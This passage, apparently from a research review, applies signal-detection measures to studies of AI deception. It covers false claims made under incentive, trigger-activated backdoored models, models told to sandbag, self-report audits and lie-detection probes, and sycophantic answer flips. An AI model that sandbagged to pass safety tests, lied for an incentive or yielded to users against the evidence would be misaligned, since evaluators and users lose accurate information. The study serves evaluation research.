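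| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.97 | 0.13 | 1% | 29% | 92% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.99 | 0.04 | 2% | 53% | 86% |

GLM-5.2 failed to recognise more entitlements than the other four models, yet the incentive never led it to make a false claim. DeepSeek-V4-Pro recognised nearly all of them and made false claims in about half of its conversations. The column without an incentive controls for the change from a yes-no question to an open dialogue, which could alter even an honest model's answers. It uses the same kind of dialogue and contains almost no false claims, so the change of format can't explain the false claims made with an incentive.

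The knowledge check covers only the entitlement, though, and an agent can also make a false claim by inventing a fee or deadline. For the 15 models with the necessary records, counting only the conversations in which the agent never mentioned what the customer was owed lowers the average rate under the incentive from 21.9% to 14.7%.

A single question may also not be enough to establish what a model believes. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) requires a model to give the same answer in five sampled replies, and discards questions where that answer is wrong. Belief and behavior should also be measured in separate conversations, as in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026), so that a model can't adjust one to fit the other.

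Confidence ratings are another option. In *Confidently Deceptive*, Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026) asked models to rate on ten-step scales how likely their answer was to be true (belief) and how firmly they could defend it (commitment). One rating may not be enough, because Kumaran found that stated confidence partly tracks commitment. When Qwen3-32B had to give a false answer that seemed honest, its deceptive answers averaged 0.44 for commitment and 0.07 for belief. Asking it to report the highest confidence it could justify raised commitment to 0.85, while belief stayed at 0.05.

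Low belief also helped to identify deceptive answers that nobody had requested. On two benchmarks, it separated them from Qwen3-32B's other answers with AUCs of 0.88 and 0.86, compared with 0.73 and 0.72 for low commitment. Some of this may be ordinary error detection, because the model that labelled answers as deceptive had the correct answers and normally did not apply the label to any answer that matched them.

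The method failed on some models trained to answer factual questions falsely whenever the prompt contained a trigger, such as a woman's name. Two of these models gave their false answers an average belief of 0.84 and 0.87. Either the training had changed what they held true, or it had also taught them to rate the false answers highly. Either way, the ratings look like those of a sincere mistake.

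Researchers can study lying without training a model to lie. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) uses Chinese models that often give false answers about topics such as the Tiananmen Square protests but sometimes answer correctly. When shown their own answers and asked to classify them as true or false, the models did nearly as well as an uncensored model. They could tell true answers from false ones, even when they had given the false answers themselves.

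### Scores below chance

Clinical psychologists have a test for people who may be faking memory loss. The psychologist shows the person some items and later asks which of two options was among them. Someone who remembers nothing will choose correctly about half the time. Someone who remembers the items but avoids the right answers can do worse, which requires knowing which answers are right.

On 100 two-option questions, guessing has about a 1% chance of getting 38 or fewer right. A score of 38% corresponds to a d' of -0.43. If the right answer is equally likely to be in each position, neither a reluctance to call anything familiar nor a preference for one position can explain a score this low.

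However, the test misses most people who fake. Suppose someone knows the answers to 60 of the 100 questions and guesses the other 40, for an expected honest score of 80. Deliberately missing 30 of the known answers lowers the expected score to 50, which looks like complete ignorance. They would have to miss 42 of the 60 to reach 38. According to *Below-Chance Blindness* (Cacioli, 2026), scores below chance are rare even among people who fake, so clinicians combine several tests.

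### Models told to underperform

Evaluators worry about the same behavior in language models, because a model that hides a dangerous ability could pass a safety test. Deliberate underperformance on a test is called sandbagging. In April 2026, Cacioli told three small models to "deliberately underperform" on ten-option questions about physics, law, psychology and economics. With 500 questions per subject, a score had to be about 6% or lower to be significantly below the 10% expected from guessing. The lowest score among the 12 combinations of model and subject was 15.6%.

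Despite the instruction to underperform, Qwen-2.5-7B and Phi-3.5-mini gave the same answer as before to between 61% and 89% of the questions in each subject. Llama-3-8B did worse than before, but mainly because its answers shifted toward two positions, with option E chosen 32% of the time and option F 26%. On physics questions where E was correct, the instruction raised its accuracy by 33 percentage points.

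The other two models could avoid right answers when the instruction was more precise. Asked for the option least likely to be correct, Qwen and Phi each scored 3% or less in two subjects. Cacioli writes that all the low scores from this prompt would survive a correction for multiple tests, but each rests on only about 167 questions. Guessing would produce each of the two 5.4% scores with a probability of roughly 3%, which isn't strong evidence across this many comparisons. The scores of 3% or less do show knowledge, but not deceit, since the models were following the instruction.

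Llama's preference for E could have come from the order of the options in the benchmark. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (Cacioli, 2026) tested this by rotating the options so that each answer moved to a new letter. Llama chose E for 51% of 2,000 questions before the rotation and 50% after it. With the options rotated, it was right 72.1% of the time when the correct answer was at E and 4.3% when it was at A. The planned test on individual questions was inconclusive because Llama kept the same letter on only 37% of them, below Cacioli's 50% standard.

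These figures also suggest that Llama was still using its knowledge. It chose E 72% of the time when E was correct. Since it chose E about half of the time overall, and E was correct for roughly a tenth of the questions, it must have chosen E about 47% of the time when E was wrong. Treating E as the "signal" answer gives an H of 0.72, an F of 0.47 and a d' of about 0.65, whereas a model that chose by position alone would have a d' of zero.

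A third study, Cacioli (2026), *Instruction Complexity Induces Positional Collapse in Adversarial LLM Evaluation*, supports this reading. Under the ordinary sandbagging instruction, two Llama models were still more accurate on the questions that were easier for them when they answered honestly, with a rank correlation of about 0.37.

The result was different when the instruction was to work out the most likely answer first and then avoid it. Llama-3-8B chose option I for 99.9% of the questions, just as it did when the prompt contained no question. It scored 9.9%, almost exactly what guessing would produce, although it had scored 38.4% on the same questions when answering honestly. An evaluator who saw only the 9.9% would have concluded that the model knew nothing about these subjects, so a chance score doesn't prove ignorance.

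Here, the clustering of answers on one letter would have been a warning sign. This sign would be less useful against a more capable model that spreads its wrong answers over all the positions. It also doesn't prove sandbagging, because an honest model that doesn't know the answer may favor one letter too.

### Asking a model about itself

An evaluator could also simply ask a model whether it underperforms on purpose. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, put 11 such yes-no questions to five ordinary models and to five others that researchers had trained to underperform in various ways. One question, for example, was whether the model had been trained to imitate a weaker one. Adding up the published labels gives these totals:

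| Models | Admitted something true | Admitted something false |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | None to admit | 3 of 11 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | None to admit | 6 of 11 |
| Gemma 3 27B, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b | None to admit | 0 of 33 |
| Five models trained to underperform | 12 of 23 | 15 of 32 |

The five trained models have a hit rate (H) of 0.52 and a false-alarm rate (F) of 0.47, which gives a d' of only 0.13, so their admissions were almost unrelated to what they had learned to do. The estimate is rough because there were so few questions, but it shows how misleading the hit rate would be on its own. For example, all five admitted that they strategically underperformed on certain tests, but both ordinary Llama models did too, so those admissions alone don't show that the audit succeeded.

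A self-report test therefore needs control models that don't have the trait, and the best control is the same model before the training that may have caused it. The test also needs questions about traits that the suspect model doesn't have. On 160 questions about four other hidden behaviors, such as inventing citations, the ordinary Llama-3.3-70B confessed falsely 31 times, compared with once for Qwen3.5-27B and four times for Qwen3.6-27B. If a model built on Llama-3.3-70B confessed on about a fifth of these questions, that wouldn't be evidence that it had the behaviors, because the ordinary model confesses just as often.

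Small differences in wording also changed the answers. Llama-3.3-70B said yes when asked if it had a "hidden objective" and no when asked if it had a "secret objective". A version trained to have such an objective gave the same two answers.

Cooney and colleagues also asked models "did you lie?" and used a probe to read the activations at the yes-no answer. On models trained to lie, the probe had a median AUC of 0.75, the same as an older probe that reads the original reply. But the new probe's balanced accuracy was 0.65, against 0.52 for the older one. Under the equal-variance model, an AUC of 0.75 allows a balanced accuracy of about 0.68 with a well-placed threshold. Judging by these medians, the older probe did much worse mainly because of its threshold, which the researchers had set so that only 1% of ordinary replies would count as lies.

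The labels in such tests are uncertain too, because to show that a model is lying, researchers first have to show what it believes, which is itself a form of lie detection. Cooney and colleagues used the models' written reasoning to establish what they believed, so their test cases include only lies that someone could detect by reading that reasoning.

### Changing an answer under pressure

Models sometimes give up an answer when a user objects, which is a form of sycophancy. Researchers often measure it with a flip rate, the share of answers that change after the objection. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) tested 11 models on short moral stories and compared each conversation with a copy that left out the user's objection.

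They also asked both whether the action was wrong and whether it was acceptable, to measure the models' bias toward answering "yes". Without pressure, this bias was at most 6.6 percentage points in either direction. Under pressure, it shifted clearly toward "no" in 37 of 90 combinations of model and objection, and toward "yes" in nine. The largest shift was 26.4 points, in Claude Sonnet 4.6 when the user was certain of the opposite view. Because the bias grows with pressure, subtracting a measurement taken beforehand would not correct the flip rate.

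Each of the two wordings receives half of this shift. Suppose a model first calls an action wrong, and an objection really changes its verdict in 20% of cases. With a shift of 26 points toward "no", the measured flip rate would be 33% for "Was it wrong?", where "no" counts as a flip, and 7% for "Was it acceptable?", where "yes" does. Averaging the two recovers the 20%, unless the rate for one wording is too close to 0% or 100% to shift fully.

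The bias also affects comparisons between models. When models restated their verdicts in open replies, how much a model gave way to a user's opposing opinion was almost unrelated to how much it gave way to a challenge without an opinion (the average rank correlation was -0.01). With yes-no questions the correlation rose to 0.65, but only to 0.34 when Huang and Zhang used just the wording in which a flip is a "yes". Some of the apparent agreement between the two kinds of pressure may therefore come from the shared shift toward "no".

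A flip can also be an improvement. Huang and Zhang repeated the test with arithmetic problems. A wrong first answer can be treated as a signal trial, a right one as a noise trial, and a change of answer as the "signal" response. When the user stated the opposite view fairly confidently, Claude Sonnet 4.6's hit rate exceeded its false-alarm rate by 51 points. It often redid the calculation, and most replies that showed new work ended with the right answer. Claude Haiku 4.5's hit rate was 16.5 points below its false-alarm rate, so it gave up right answers more often than wrong ones. It changed its answer in 98% of the replies that showed no new work.

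Haiku's behavior is a failure of judgment, but it isn't necessarily dishonest. The model may have treated the user's confidence as evidence and changed its mind, or it may have kept its view and said what the user wanted to hear. Asking again in a new conversation would show what the model believes without the objection, but not whether the objection had changed its belief. It would be more informative to keep the objection in the conversation and ask the model to rate separately how likely its new answer is to be true, although the same pressure could distort that rating.
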